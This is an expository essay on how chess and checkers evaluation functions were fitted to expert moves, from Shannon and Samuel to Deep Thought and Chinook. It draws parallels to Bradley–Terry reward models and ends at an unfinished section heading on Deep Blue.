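# What decades of tuning game evaluation functions reveal about learning objectives from expert choices

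## Evaluation functions and what a choice reveals about them

An evaluation function is a formula or neural network that expresses as a number how good a board game position is for one side. Programs that play chess, checkers or shogi (the Japanese relative of chess) need one because they cannot calculate most positions through to the end of the game. Programmers wrote the first evaluation functions by hand. Since the 1960s they have also fitted them to the recorded moves of strong players, assuming that a function that prefers the experts' moves will also judge positions well. But fitted functions have often reproduced the experts' moves while misjudging positions. Developers of language models now use the same kind of fitting to teach a model which answers people prefer.

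### How a program picks a move

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, set out the design on which most early chess programs rested. In principle every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and a function that returned +1, −1 or 0 accordingly would allow perfect play with a look one move ahead. The matchstick game Nim has a function of this kind, simple enough to work out by hand. Chess has no known equivalent, and calculating every line of play from the starting position would mean following about 10^120 of them. Shannon therefore proposed an approximation:

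value = 9 × (lead in queens) + 5 × (lead in rooks) + 3 × (lead in bishops and knights) + 1 × (lead in pawns) − 0.5 × (surplus of weak pawns) + 0.1 × (lead in legal moves)

Each lead or surplus is White's count minus Black's, and weak pawns are those that are doubled, backward or isolated. The differences in brackets are built from features, which are measurable properties of the position, and the number in front of each difference is a weight, which sets how much those features count. A further term gives the king a weight of 200, more than everything else on the board combined, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. If White is a queen ahead but has two more isolated pawns than Black and ten fewer legal moves, the value is 9 − 1 − 1 = 7. Shannon offered the weights of 0.5 for weak pawns and 0.1 for legal moves as rough guesses and wrote that the relative values "should be determined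 by some experimental procedure". Fitting the weights to expert moves is one such procedure.

A sum like this ignores what is about to happen on the board, so the program also looks ahead. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes the standard method, minimax search. The program plays out all sequences of moves to some depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player), evaluates the resulting positions, and passes the numbers back towards the current position. On its own turns it takes the highest number among the continuations, and on the opponent's turns it takes the lowest, since the opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine end positions. The worst outcomes for White after the three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move and expects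 +1.

The sequence of best moves for both sides is called the principal variation. The search gives the current position the evaluation of the position at the end of that line, which may be many plies away. The evaluation function therefore mostly evaluates positions that never appear on the board.

Stopping at a fixed depth causes trouble when the last move is half of an exchange. If the search ends just after White captures a queen, the formula puts White nine points ahead, although Black recaptures on the next move. Programs deal with this through quiescence search, a short extra search from each end position that plays out captures (in some programs also checks and pawn promotions), so that the program evaluates only settled positions. This only partly solves the problem. Marsland gives an example of the horizon effect, in which a program that is bound to lose its queen first sacrifices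 four pawns, one after another, because each sacrifice pushes the loss of the queen past the depth of the search.

### Elo ratings and move agreement

A programmer who changes the weights needs to know whether the program has improved. The most direct evidence is playing strength, meaning results in games against other players, and the usual unit is the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A is

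1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Equal ratings give 0.50, and a lead of 200 points gives 0.76. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, compared the system with 7.7 million tournament games. Players with the white pieces who were rated 2500 and met opponents rated 2300 won 69.3 per cent of the time and drew 17.3 per cent. That is an average score of 0.78, slightly more than the formula gives, as one would expect from the advantage of moving first.

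The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, calls the scale arbitrary in its rating regulations. After each game, the federation multiplies the difference between a player's actual and expected score by 10, 20 or 40, depending on the player, and adds the result to the player's rating.

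The closer two versions of a program are in strength, the more games it takes to tell them apart, up to several tens of thousands according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning*. A faster measure is move agreement, the share of test positions in which the program chooses the move the expert played. Its use rests on the hypothesis, stated by Hoki and Kaneko (2014) in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, that a program plays better the more often it agrees with the expert. They recommend measuring agreement on positions kept out of the training data, so that a function can't score well just by memorising its examples.

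The hypothesis is reasonable but unproven. Chess Programming Wiki warns that a program that does well on test positions will not necessarily do well in matches. This is partly because move agreement counts all misses equally. A program that differs from the expert in forty positions out of a hundred may have chosen an equally good move in all forty, or it may have made a losing move in three of them.

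### Turning choices into a loss

The positions that a player's different legal moves lead to are called siblings. When an expert plays a move, we can reasonably infer that the resulting position is better for the expert than its siblings, so a good evaluation function should score it higher. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves, so one recorded move yields about 29 comparisons, and a game of forty moves a side yields more than two thousand. Each comparison is between the chosen move and one alternative, and we can't tell from the game record whether the second-best move was nearly as good or whether the worst one lost at once.

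Training needs a loss, a number that is smaller the better the function fits the choices. The simplest one counts, over all training positions, the siblings that score at least as high as the expert's choice. In the notation of Hoki and Kaneko, with e for the evaluation function, d for the position after the expert's move and m for a sibling, it is

loss = sum of H(e(m) − e(d)),

where H(x) is 1 if x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. If the chosen position scores 1.2 and its siblings score 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 2. A loss of zero means that the function agrees with the expert everywhere in the training data, at least when the program looks one ply ahead.

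Counts are hard to optimise because a small change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, so the usual methods, which follow the slope of the loss, have no slope to follow. Hoki and Kaneko replace the step function with a smooth S-shaped curve. They also compare the positions at the end of each move's principal variation, instead of the siblings themselves, so that the loss depends on the search results the function produces.

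A second route to a smooth loss starts from a theory of how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item i a score s(i) and treats each comparison as noisy:

probability that i is preferred to j = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(i) − s(j))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log(probability of the observed choice). A pair ranked correctly with a lead of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, and a pair ranked wrongly by the same margin adds 2.13. The Elo formula is the same model in other units, with one unit of s equal to about 174 rating points. Hoki and Kaneko's smooth curve is, apart from a constant that sets its steepness, the Bradley–Terry probability that the sibling beats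 the expert's choice. Their loss adds up these probabilities, which makes it a smoothed count of wrong comparisons.

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it to people's choices between answers to the same prompt, then use it to train another model or select among that model's answers. Its training has the same form as tuning an evaluation function on expert choices, with the prompt in place of the position and the answers in place of the siblings. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss from the Bradley–Terry model and shows that it depends only on the difference between the answers' scores.

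### What choices leave undetermined

Suppose an evaluation function is a weighted sum that reproduces every choice in the data. Multiplying all its weights by the same positive constant multiplies every difference between scores by that constant. No difference changes sign, so the function still makes the same choices and the counting loss stays the same. Search also makes the same choices, because the multiplication doesn't change which score is highest or lowest. Choices alone therefore cannot fix the scale of an evaluation function, and Hoki and Kaneko needed an extra constraint to stop the fitted piece values from drifting.

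The Bradley–Terry model avoids this only by assuming how erratically people choose. Under that assumption, a lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88, so if people prefer i to j in 73 per cent of repeated comparisons, the lead must be 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that once the amount of noise is also learned, multiplying scores and noise by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Another difficulty arises when each pair occurs only once, as most positions after the opening do in game records. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that a model free to fit such one-sided data can keep lowering its loss by pushing the differences in score towards infinity. In practice, regularisation or the smoothness of the network limits them.

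None of this affects the choice of move, but it matters to anyone who wants to read the score as a chance of winning. Chess ratings are a real example, because they had drifted away from the results they were supposed to predict. Milvang recounts that in March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings between 1000 and 2000, cutting each one's distance from 2000 to 60 per cent of what it had been. A player rated 1900 moved to 1940 and a player rated 1400 moved to 1640. The order of the players stayed the same, but by the Elo formula the stronger player's expected score against the weaker one fell from 0.95 to 0.85.

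The other ambiguity does more damage. Take a position p at which an expert made a choice, and add the same amount b(p) to the scores of all the positions that can follow from it. For any two siblings i and j,

(s(i) + b(p)) − (s(j) + b(p)) = s(i) − s(j).

The added amount cancels, so neither the counting loss nor the Bradley–Terry loss changes, and assumptions about noise do not help. The amount b(p) can also be different for every position. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, where the free amount is a constant that depends on the prompt. Adding the same constant to every score would be harmless, like the 500 extra rating points, but an amount that varies from one position to the next distorts comparisons between positions with different parents.

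The room for such offsets depends on the evaluation function. In a weighted sum, a feature affects a comparison only through the difference between its values in the two siblings. A knight's value can be learned from positions where one legal move loses a knight and another saves it, and the learned weight then applies to every position. But if no legal move can shelter an exposed king or expose it further, the exposure adds the same amount to every sibling, so the expert's choice carries no information about how bad the exposure is. A large neural network can distinguish far more kinds of position than Shannon's formula, and probably has more room to give some of them an offset that no comparison in the data would correct.

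An invented example shows the consequence. A player can reach position X or position Y, and will have the move in either.

| Comes from | True winning chance | Score given |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| X | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Y | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Every score under X is 0.50 too high, and the scores under Y are exact. The function still correctly ranks the first continuation best in both positions, so its move agreement is 100 per cent and its counting loss is zero. Its Bradley–Terry loss is exactly what the true winning chances would give, so it provides no basis for lowering 0.80 to 0.30.

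At the earlier point where the player must steer towards X or Y, search passes back 0.80 for X and 0.45 for Y, so the program heads for X. Its real chance there is 0.30, and it has given up a chance of 0.45. If the training data had included an expert's choice of Y at this point, comparing 0.80 with 0.45 would have exposed the error. Whether an offset survives training therefore depends on how far the training comparisons cover the kinds of case the function will later have to evaluate.

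Search constantly makes comparisons of this sort. Marsland gives an average of 35 legal moves per chess position. At that rate, a full four-ply search ends in about 1.5 million positions with nearly 43,000 different parents, and each group of siblings could have its own offset. The program takes the highest value at its own turns, so one overrated group within reach can be enough to decide the move. An underrated group can do the same because the program takes the lowest value at the opponent's turns.

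Reward models have a direct counterpart to X and Y. *ResponseRank* observes that if people have only compared poems with poems and code with code, the data doesn't support comparing a poem's score with a program's. Other kinds of information can make these scores comparable. In games, this information can come from the results, which give a position a value without comparing it with its siblings. For reward models, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proposes labels that place a single answer relative to two fixed thresholds, and proves that under its noise model these labels determine both the scores and the amount of noise.

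## Learning from book moves in checkers and early chess, 1959–1987

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was the first well-known program to learn its own evaluation function. Samuel trained it on the results of its own searches and, some years later, on the recorded moves of checkers masters. Chess programmers took up the idea of learning from experts' moves in the 1980s.

### The program's own search as the target

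Samuel described the earlier learner in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of 16 features, which the program picked from a list of 38, plus a separate term for the lead in pieces. At each move the program stored the position's static score, calculated from the formula alone. At its next turn it searched several plies ahead and subtracted the stored score from the search result. A positive difference suggested that the static score had been too low, so features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of the difference, and set the weights from these correlations.

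Search makes up for some of the flaws in an evaluation function, so the score from searching ahead is usually better than the static score of the same position. Samuel reasoned that if the static score could be made to match the searched score perfectly, evaluating a position would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

However, two scores can also agree because neither contains any information. In a footnote, Samuel gave the example of a program that counts the squares on the board. Every position gets the same score, so the difference between the two scores is always zero, but the score doesn't distinguish a won game from a lost one. Samuel prevented this by holding the piece-lead term fixed. Captures then changed the score whatever the other weights were, so the static score had something to predict.

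The fixed term also determined which game the program played. Samuel noted that if the term's sign were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and training would only make it better at that. The program's static and searched scores could agree equally well in either game. Samuel therefore regarded the term as part of the definition of the task, which the experimenter should set.

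In training, two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights for the whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. The learning was erratic. Over the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some time, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign. The program was also "frequently fooled by bad play on the part of its opponent". When an opponent blundered, the score from the program's search rose, and the program credited the features of the position before the blunder.

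Samuel then made the corrections smaller when the difference was positive, introduced new features less often and changed two other rules. In the next 28 games the weights were much steadier, and Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. The program played a good middle game, but its openings were weak. It still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one when the lone king sheltered in a double corner.

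### Masters' moves as the target

In 1959 Samuel used published games only as a test. The program chose its own move in each position, compared it with the book move, and then played the book move. Samuel deliberately did not tell the learner that the book moves were good. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he made the book moves the training target.

Samuel used about 250,000 positions from master play, mostly from drawn games. Where a game had a winner, he used only the winner's moves. The method treated the book move as the only correct one, which Samuel acknowledged was sometimes false, because several moves may be good or the master may have made a mistake. He expected the process to approach the best evaluation function that the available features allowed, given enough moves, mostly correct books and adjustments of the right size. The program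 could study 300 to 600 book moves a minute, compared with about one a minute in actual play.

Samuel measured agreement with the coefficient

C = (L − H) / (L + H).

Over all positions, L is the number of alternatives that the function scores below the book move, and H is the number it scores equal to or above the book move. H is the counting loss from the previous section. C is 1 if every alternative scores below the book move and −1 if none does. The share of comparisons that the function gets right is (1 + C)/2, so a C of 0.48 means it gets 74 per cent of them right.

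Samuel also used a version of this formula to set the weights in a weighted sum. For each feature separately, the program counted the alternatives that gave it a lower value than the book move did and those that gave it a higher value, ignoring ties. If a feature was lower after 60 alternatives and higher after 20, its C was (60 − 20)/80 = 0.5, which became its weight. Samuel was surprised that such a simple rule worked better than the others tried. One weakness is that two features that measure nearly the same thing each receive full weight.

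A weighted sum also can't represent interactions between features. Control of the back row, for example, adds the same amount whether or not the opponent also controls the centre. Samuel tried to capture such interactions with signature tables. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, developed the first successful version of this approach. A signature table has an entry for every combination of values of a small group of features. In the version with the best results, 27 features fell into nine groups of three. In each group, one feature could take seven values, one five and one three, so each table had 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 entries. The program rounded the outputs of these tables to five levels and used them to look up entries in three further tables. It then used the outputs of those three tables to look up the evaluation in a final table. Each of six phases of the game had its own set of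 tables.

To train a table, the program kept two totals, A and D, for each entry. When the master had rejected n alternatives, the program added n to A for the book move's entry and 1 to D for each rejected move's entry. An entry's value was (A − D)/(A + D).

This arithmetic has the ambiguity described in the previous section. Suppose a player is in serious trouble and all nine legal moves lead to the same entry. The book move adds 8 to A, and the eight rejected moves add 8 to D. If the entry occurs only in this way, its value is zero, the same as for an even position. An entry that occurs only in won positions where every move keeps the win also gets zero.

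On the measure it was fitted to, the new method did much better than the weighted sum:

| Book moves analysed | C, weighted sum | C, signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 5,446 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The weighted sum levelled off at 63 per cent of comparisons correct, and the tables at 74 per cent. These figures come from a one-ply search, except where captures were pending. In a test on 895 moves, the tables scored the book move above every alternative 38 per cent of the time. In another 26 per cent, exactly one alternative scored as high or higher. Samuel argued that checkers positions often offer two equally good moves, so he added the two figures and estimated that the program would find an acceptable move 64 per cent of the time without search. No one checked whether the moves in the second group were equally good.

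Griffith kept working on the question and in 1974 published a comparison of three learning procedures for checkers. The Chess Programming Wiki lists it among the early papers on tuning.

### What happened when the checkers program played

Better agreement with masters did not guarantee good play. Even after 100,000 book positions, the tables had empty entries because some combinations of features hardly ever occur in master games. The program still needed scores for these combinations, because its search examined very many positions that neither side would choose to reach. Samuel had at first found the empty entries reassuring, since such combinations should be rare in the program's games too. Until the program had seen a fairly large number of book moves, its play was "somewhat erratic".

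Samuel estimated missing table entries from related ones, for instance by averaging the entries on either side. Sometimes he could only assume that a feature's effect did not depend on the other features, which he called "a very dangerous form of extrapolation". The tables were meant to remove that assumption, but he had to make it again for the least familiar positions.

The program's results against strong players were modest. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four games of a match played by mail and drew a hurried game across the board. The program used the weighted sum in these games, with weights from roughly 150,000 book positions. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, later beat newer versions on two occasions. Samuel reported no match between the signature tables and the weighted sum, so the case for the tables rested on the agreement figures.

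In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled expecting the tables to become vastly superior with more training, but wrote that these hopes "were never realized". Even players below master strength found the program's limitations and steered it into kinds of position that it played very badly. Samuel does not say there which kinds these were. Missing features would explain the failure, and so would gaps in the book data, since an opponent looking for weaknesses has no reason to keep to positions that arise in master play.

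Samuel partly blamed the kind of evidence available. The program had data on which moves the experts made, but not on their reasons or how much weight they gave each feature. It had to credit or blame all the features of a position more or less indiscriminately and rely on averages to distinguish between them. Samuel now called it a grievous omission that experts had given the program no instruction about their thinking.

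### Fitting chess programs to grandmaster moves

Thomas Nitsche brought the method to chess in *A Learning Chess Program* (1982). According to Chess Programming Wiki, he fitted the weights by least squares, minimising the mean squared error of a cost computed from the program's and the grandmaster's chosen moves. Tony Marsland extended the approach in *Evaluation-Function Factors* (1985).

A squared error improves on Samuel's counts by measuring how far the program's preferred move scores above the grandmaster's. If the lead is 0.1 in one position and 2 in another, the squares are 0.01 and 4, so the second position affects the fit far more. But halving all the weights, which changes none of the program's choices, cuts the error to a quarter, and setting them all to zero eliminates it. A squared error therefore needs some limit on the range of the scores, for the same reason that Samuel had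 to keep the piece-lead term fixed.

Both fits relied on the assumption that a program plays better when its weights bring its choices closer to a grandmaster's. The wiki's account of them mentions no games that tested this. A few years later, the developers of the chess machine Deep Thought looked into it and concluded that better agreement was "not really the same thing" as stronger play, according to *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004).

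In a two-part 1987 article, *How to Extract Relevant Knowledge from Grandmaster Games*, Dap Hartmann studied grandmaster games to find out which features were worth putting into a chess program. The second part dealt with mobility, the number of moves available to a player. According to Gomboc and colleagues' summary of a 1989 follow-up, Hartmann compared winners and losers in 62,965 positions from tournament and match games. Material made the largest difference, and all the other features together contributed about as much as material. Hartmann put the threshold for a decisive advantage at 1.5 pawns.

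Game results contain information about a position's value that choices between sibling positions don't. But Hartmann's approach assumes that what correlates with winning in grandmaster games will also help a program win. A lead of 1.5 pawns may be decisive for a grandmaster who knows how to convert it, but much less so for a program that doesn't.

### The program that gave up its queen

An often-told anecdote, with no known paper behind it, shows how this assumption can fail. A program learns from a large collection of grandmaster games that players who sacrifice their queen usually win, so it gives up its own queen at the first opportunity. The mistake is real even if the story may not be. A grandmaster gives up the queen after seeing a forced win or at least strong compensation, so the sacrifice is a sign of a win that the rest of the position makes possible.

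Suppose a collection of grandmaster games contains 50 queen sacrifices, 45 of which led to wins. A program that learns only from the positions reached and the results will learn that players without a queen won 90 per cent of these games. It has no examples of pointless queen losses, because grandmasters avoid them.

Samuel's book-move method offers some protection here because it also counts the rejected moves. Suppose the same collection has 10,000 positions in which exactly one legal move would have lost the queen for nothing, and the grandmaster played another move. Those positions add 10,000 to L for the feature "lead in queens". If each of the 50 sacrifices had 29 alternatives that kept the queen, they add 1,450 to H. C is then (10,000 − 1,450)/11,450, or about 0.75, so the program learns to value a lead in queens.

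A milder case of the same error appeared in the mid-1990s with NeuroChess. Thrun's *Learning to Play the Game of Chess* presented the program, which trained a neural network to predict the results of games. Each training game began with moves from a grandmaster database, and the program then played it to the end against itself. In one published game, a version that took about 90 per cent of its training positions from expert play brought its queen to the centre of the board within three moves. This is usually a poor idea because the opponent can develop pieces while attacking the queen.

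Thrun traced the habit to the database of grandmaster games. When a grandmaster puts the queen in the centre, it is usually safe there, and in those games a central queen was correlated with winning. From this, NeuroChess "falsely" concluded that the centre was a good place for a queen. The effect disappeared when the program played more of its training moves itself, probably because its own games included unsafe queens and what happened to them. Self-play made training much slower, since every move required a search.

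## Deep Thought's tuning on grandmaster games, 1988

In 1988 Deep Thought, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play, according to *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), an account of its successor. That spring Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of the team, wrote a program that adjusted Deep Thought's weights to fit grandmaster games. His *Eval Tuning in Deep Thought* (Nowatzyk, 2000) is an unusually detailed record of what can go wrong in such a fit, describing the faults the team found in successive versions and the changes it made. He wrote it from memory 12 years later, to go with the published source code, and told readers to expect errors and omissions. He gives no match scores, so when he writes that a version played "slightly better", readers can't convert that into rating points.

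### Games, features and stored searches

The team had 868 grandmaster games and used only the winner's moves, leaving out the first few of each game. If the winners averaged thirty moves after the opening, that comes to about 26,000 positions, roughly a tenth of what Samuel had for checkers.

Deep Thought's evaluation function was a weighted sum of roughly 100 features. Murray Campbell designed it and guessed the initial weights. The hardware looked up scores in tables with nearly 40,000 entries. The machine calculated these entries from the weights before each search, so that it could adapt the entries to the stage of the game. The tuning program therefore had to find only about 100 values.

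Deep Thought searched the positions in advance, to a depth of three plies plus quiescence search, and the team stored the resulting trees of moves and replies. The tuning program did not contain the rules of chess and only walked through these trees. Chess programs normally save time by skipping lines that cannot affect the result, but these trees had to be complete because a line that is irrelevant under one set of weights may decide the result under another.

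For each legal move, the tuning program used the current weights to find the end position that the search would select. It then passed that position's features back up the tree along with the score. Each move's score was therefore still a weighted sum of those features, so the program could fit the weights with ordinary algebra.

### The least-squares fit

Like Nitsche, the team fitted the weights by least squares, here to bring the formula's scores as close as possible to a list of target scores. A single fit to the true value of every position would have given the best weights, but the team didn't know those values, so Nowatzyk used Deep Thought's own scores as the starting targets. Fitting to those scores unchanged returns the old weights, and he found this useful for checking the mathematics.

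To bring in the grandmasters' choices, he raised the target for the position after the grandmaster's move by an amount he called the force. He lowered the target for the position after each of the n other legal moves by the force divided by n. The program fitted new weights to these targets, recalculated the scores and repeated the process until the number of matching moves stopped rising.

An invented position has three legal moves, and the evaluation function has two features, mobility and the number of pawns sheltering the king. The weights are 10 for mobility and 5 for shelter, on Deep Thought's scale, where a pawn was worth 128. Scores and feature values are measured as changes from the position before the move, and the force is 12.

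| Move | Mobility | Shelter | Old score | Target | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster's move | +1 | +1 | 15 | 15 + 12 = 27 | 20 |
| Move A | +3 | −1 | 25 | 25 − 6 = 19 | 20 |
| Move B | −1 | −2 | −20 | −20 − 6 = −26 | −30 |

The program initially rates move A highest. No pair of weights matches all three targets, but the closest fit leaves mobility at 10 and raises shelter to 10. The grandmaster's move then ties with A. A second round with the same force raises shelter to 15, and the grandmaster's move leads by 25 to 15. The real program fitted all its positions together, so a weight changed substantially only if many positions favored changing it in the same direction.

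In the example, the force adds 12 to one target and subtracts 6 from each of the other two, so the average target equals the average old score. That average came from Campbell's initial guesses. Any error in it was an offset of the kind described in the first section, and the force did not correct it.

Nowatzyk also tried to keep tactics out of the fit. If a move changed the score by more than 64, or half a pawn, the program ignored that data point, on the assumption that the evaluation function could not capture what was happening. This would remove most moves that simply lose a piece, but also many of the pawn sacrifices that grandmasters make for an attack, which are some of the best evidence in the games of what an attack is worth.

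### Inflated scores and agreement without better play

At first Nowatzyk added the force to the grandmaster's move and left the other targets unchanged. This led to what he calls "value inflation". In the example above, a bonus of 12 without any deductions raises the shelter weight from 5 to 7, but also the mobility weight from 10 to about 11.1, even though mobility favours the wrong move. All three scores move further from zero, while A's lead over the grandmaster's move shrinks only from 10 to 8.2. Lowering the other targets corrected this.

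With that change the program matched more grandmaster moves, but Deep Thought did not really play better. One possible reason was that the machine searched nine or more plies deep in games, while the team could manage only three in tuning. Deeper searches during tuning gave better results, which surprised Nowatzyk a little, since one could argue that an evaluation should not depend on the search.

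He suggested that positions several moves apart differ in more ways, so comparing them gives more information about how to weigh the features against each other. Tuning did give the team a better understanding of the relative values of the pieces and how these change as pieces leave the board. In play, the search compares positions even further apart, so deeper tuning searches also cover more of the comparisons made in play. Gomboc and colleagues also found that larger searches improved learning when they later tuned the chess program Crafty.

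A constant force is also the same for a near miss and a gross error. The next version made the force depend on how far the program was off, and the team debated which formula to use. If the program is off by 10 in one position and by 40 in another, a linear rule gives the second position four times the force of the first, a quadratic rule 16 times, a square-root rule twice, and a reciprocal rule a quarter.

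The argument for the reciprocal rule was that adjusting weights can probably fix a small error, whereas a large one is more likely to come from a concept missing from the evaluation function. Forcing the existing weights to compensate for the missing concept would only make the evaluation of other positions worse. No rule was best in general. The choice depended on which weights the team was tuning, and Nowatzyk writes that choosing became largely a matter of trial and error.

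Another version based the force on the number of moves that scored higher than the grandmaster's, a count close to the one Samuel had used in checkers.

### The scores move closer together

After these changes Deep Thought matched more grandmaster moves and played slightly better, but its play became more erratic. The range of scores its evaluation function produced during a search became smaller, and the scores of good and bad moves moved closer together.

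Part of the explanation may be that shrinking all the scores also shrinks the error, as with Nitsche's squared error. But the narrower range came from balancing the features against one another, and the team did not find that the positional weights had simply shrunk.

Suppose, for example, that mobility and control of the centre usually rise together, and both have a weight of 10. A move that adds 2 to each gains 40 points. If the weights change to 12 and −8, the same move gains only 8, although the weights are about as large as before. Someone reading the list of weights could easily miss this drop, because it depends on how the features combine in real positions.

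A narrow range of scores makes errors more harmful. If a good move scores 40 points more than a bad one and the evaluation is typically off by 15, the order will usually be right. If the gap is only 10, errors of the same size will often reverse the order. Deep Thought also compared a vast number of end positions in each search, so these errors had many chances to change its move. This would explain how its play could improve a little on average and still become more erratic.

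The team responded by adding another term, named "variance compensation" in the source code, that pushed the fit to keep a certain variance in the scores. It had much the same purpose as the piece-lead term that Samuel held fixed, and developers of reward models have also had to pay attention to the spread of scores. However, a variance term only keeps the scores spread out and does not determine which positions should score high.

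### Rare features and the best time to stop

Tuning all the weights at once was a mistake because some features occurred so rarely in the grandmaster games that their weights could come out wrong. If a feature matters in only six positions, and in five of them the grandmaster chose the move with that feature for an unrelated reason, the fit will probably overvalue it. Nowatzyk concluded that 868 games were not really enough for so many weights. The tuning program let the team choose which weights to tune in each run and edit the others by hand.

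The program usually needed 20 to 30 tuning iterations to reach its highest agreement with the grandmasters, but the best sets of weights usually appeared after 10 to 15. The team was therefore better off stopping while agreement was still rising.

There are two plausible reasons for this. The later rounds may have fitted quirks of these games, in which case agreement on other grandmaster games would have stopped rising earlier. Or the program may have become better at predicting grandmasters in general while its evaluations became less useful in search. Testing on games kept out of the tuning could have distinguished these explanations, but Nowatzyk doesn't mention any such games.

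Late in the project, the team also let the program tune individual table entries. It could then learn, for example, a separate bonus for each step of a pawn's advance, instead of a bonus that changed by the same amount with every step. The overall effect was minor, and the team had too little computing time to take the idea much further.

### How the team found the faults

The team could not have found most of these faults by measuring agreement with the grandmasters' moves, because agreement was rising while the faults developed. To measure playing strength, the team mostly ran self-play tournaments from various starting positions. It also made histograms of how many moves the program ranked above the grandmaster's, which distinguish near misses from cases where half the legal moves scored higher. Nowatzyk advised taking the histograms with "a large grain of salt", because a three-ply search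 can't separate poor positional judgement from a missed tactic.

Campbell inspected the tuned tables and found strange curves, some of which turned out to be known chess heuristics that no one had put into the evaluation function. The bonus for advancing pawns, for instance, had become steeper near the centre of the board and levelled off towards the promotion squares. This was encouraging because the program had found the pattern in the games. But inspection can only confirm patterns the inspector already knows, so a curve that matches no familiar rule could be either a discovery or an accident of the data.

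Self-play also fails to expose some faults. If two versions of a program lack the same concept, neither will exploit the mistakes the other makes as a result, so the fault can persist through any number of games.

A later experiment provides some of the missing match results. In 2024 Ablett posted a working build of the code on a chess programming forum (*Deep Thought's eval tuning program*). In the same thread, Antonio Torrecillas reported putting Deep Thought's evaluation function into his own program, Simplex, and refitting the weights by least squares to 945,000 online games. He derived the targets from the results of the games, not from the players' choices of moves. He compared the new weights with those Deep Thought had probably used at a tournament in 1988.

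Each set of weights played 2,000 games against the program Komodo 12 at each of three search depths. At one ply, the old weights trailed Komodo by 317 rating points and the new ones by 298. The gaps were 221 and 238 points at two plies, and 107 and 101 at three. Torrecillas put the margin of error at 15 points for each figure and concluded that the two sets were indistinguishable.

A thousand times as many games, with a different kind of target, did not produce clearly better weights. The features may have been the main limit by then. Fast online games may also be a poor source of targets, or differences might appear only in deeper searches, so the test doesn't settle whether 868 games were enough.

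### Chinook and Anantharaman's study

Other programmers had trouble reusing the method. In 1990 Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried it on the checkers program Chinook, but according to Chess Programming Wiki, their results never matched those of their hand-tuned weights. Those weights set a high standard. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) reports that Chinook came second to the champion Marion Tinsley at the 1990 US National Open, which made it the first program to earn the right to play for a human world championship. Tinsley narrowly beat it, 7.5 to 6.5, in an exhibition match that December.

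Automatic tuning could still work for Chinook despite this failure. A decade later, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001), in *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, used temporal-difference learning to obtain weights that could compete with those the team had tuned over five years. Temporal-difference learning is a general form of Samuel's 1959 method and does not need an expert's choice as the target.

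Thomas Anantharaman, another member of the Deep Thought team, had more success with expert moves. In *Evaluation Tuning for Computer Chess* (1997), he tuned a software version of Deep Thought on a database of master games. He used linear discriminant methods, which look for the weighted sum that best separates two groups, here the moves masters chose and those they rejected. His algorithms maximised move agreement directly. He also studied the trade-off between computing speed and the risk of getting stuck at a local maximum, where no small change to the weights helps even though a better set exists.

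He then measured playing strength in 500-game matches against a fixed program. About a week of tuning from scratch reached 98 per cent of the evaluation function's performance. Tuning from the best weights the program had used so far gained 34 rating points.

A gain of 34 points corresponds to scoring about 55 per cent against a previously equal opponent. If it was calculated from the difference between two 500-game matches, its standard error is around 20 points, so the gain is probably real but not certain. The result of tuning from scratch is in some ways more impressive, because it suggests that masters' moves contain most of the information needed to set the weights once someone has chosen good features.

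These results need not conflict with Nowatzyk's. Deep Thought's best weights also came from tuning on grandmaster moves, after agreement had risen well above its starting level. The two measures diverged only in the later iterations. Anantharaman also used a different method and a different database, either of which could have delayed or prevented the divergence.

### Deep Blue's weights

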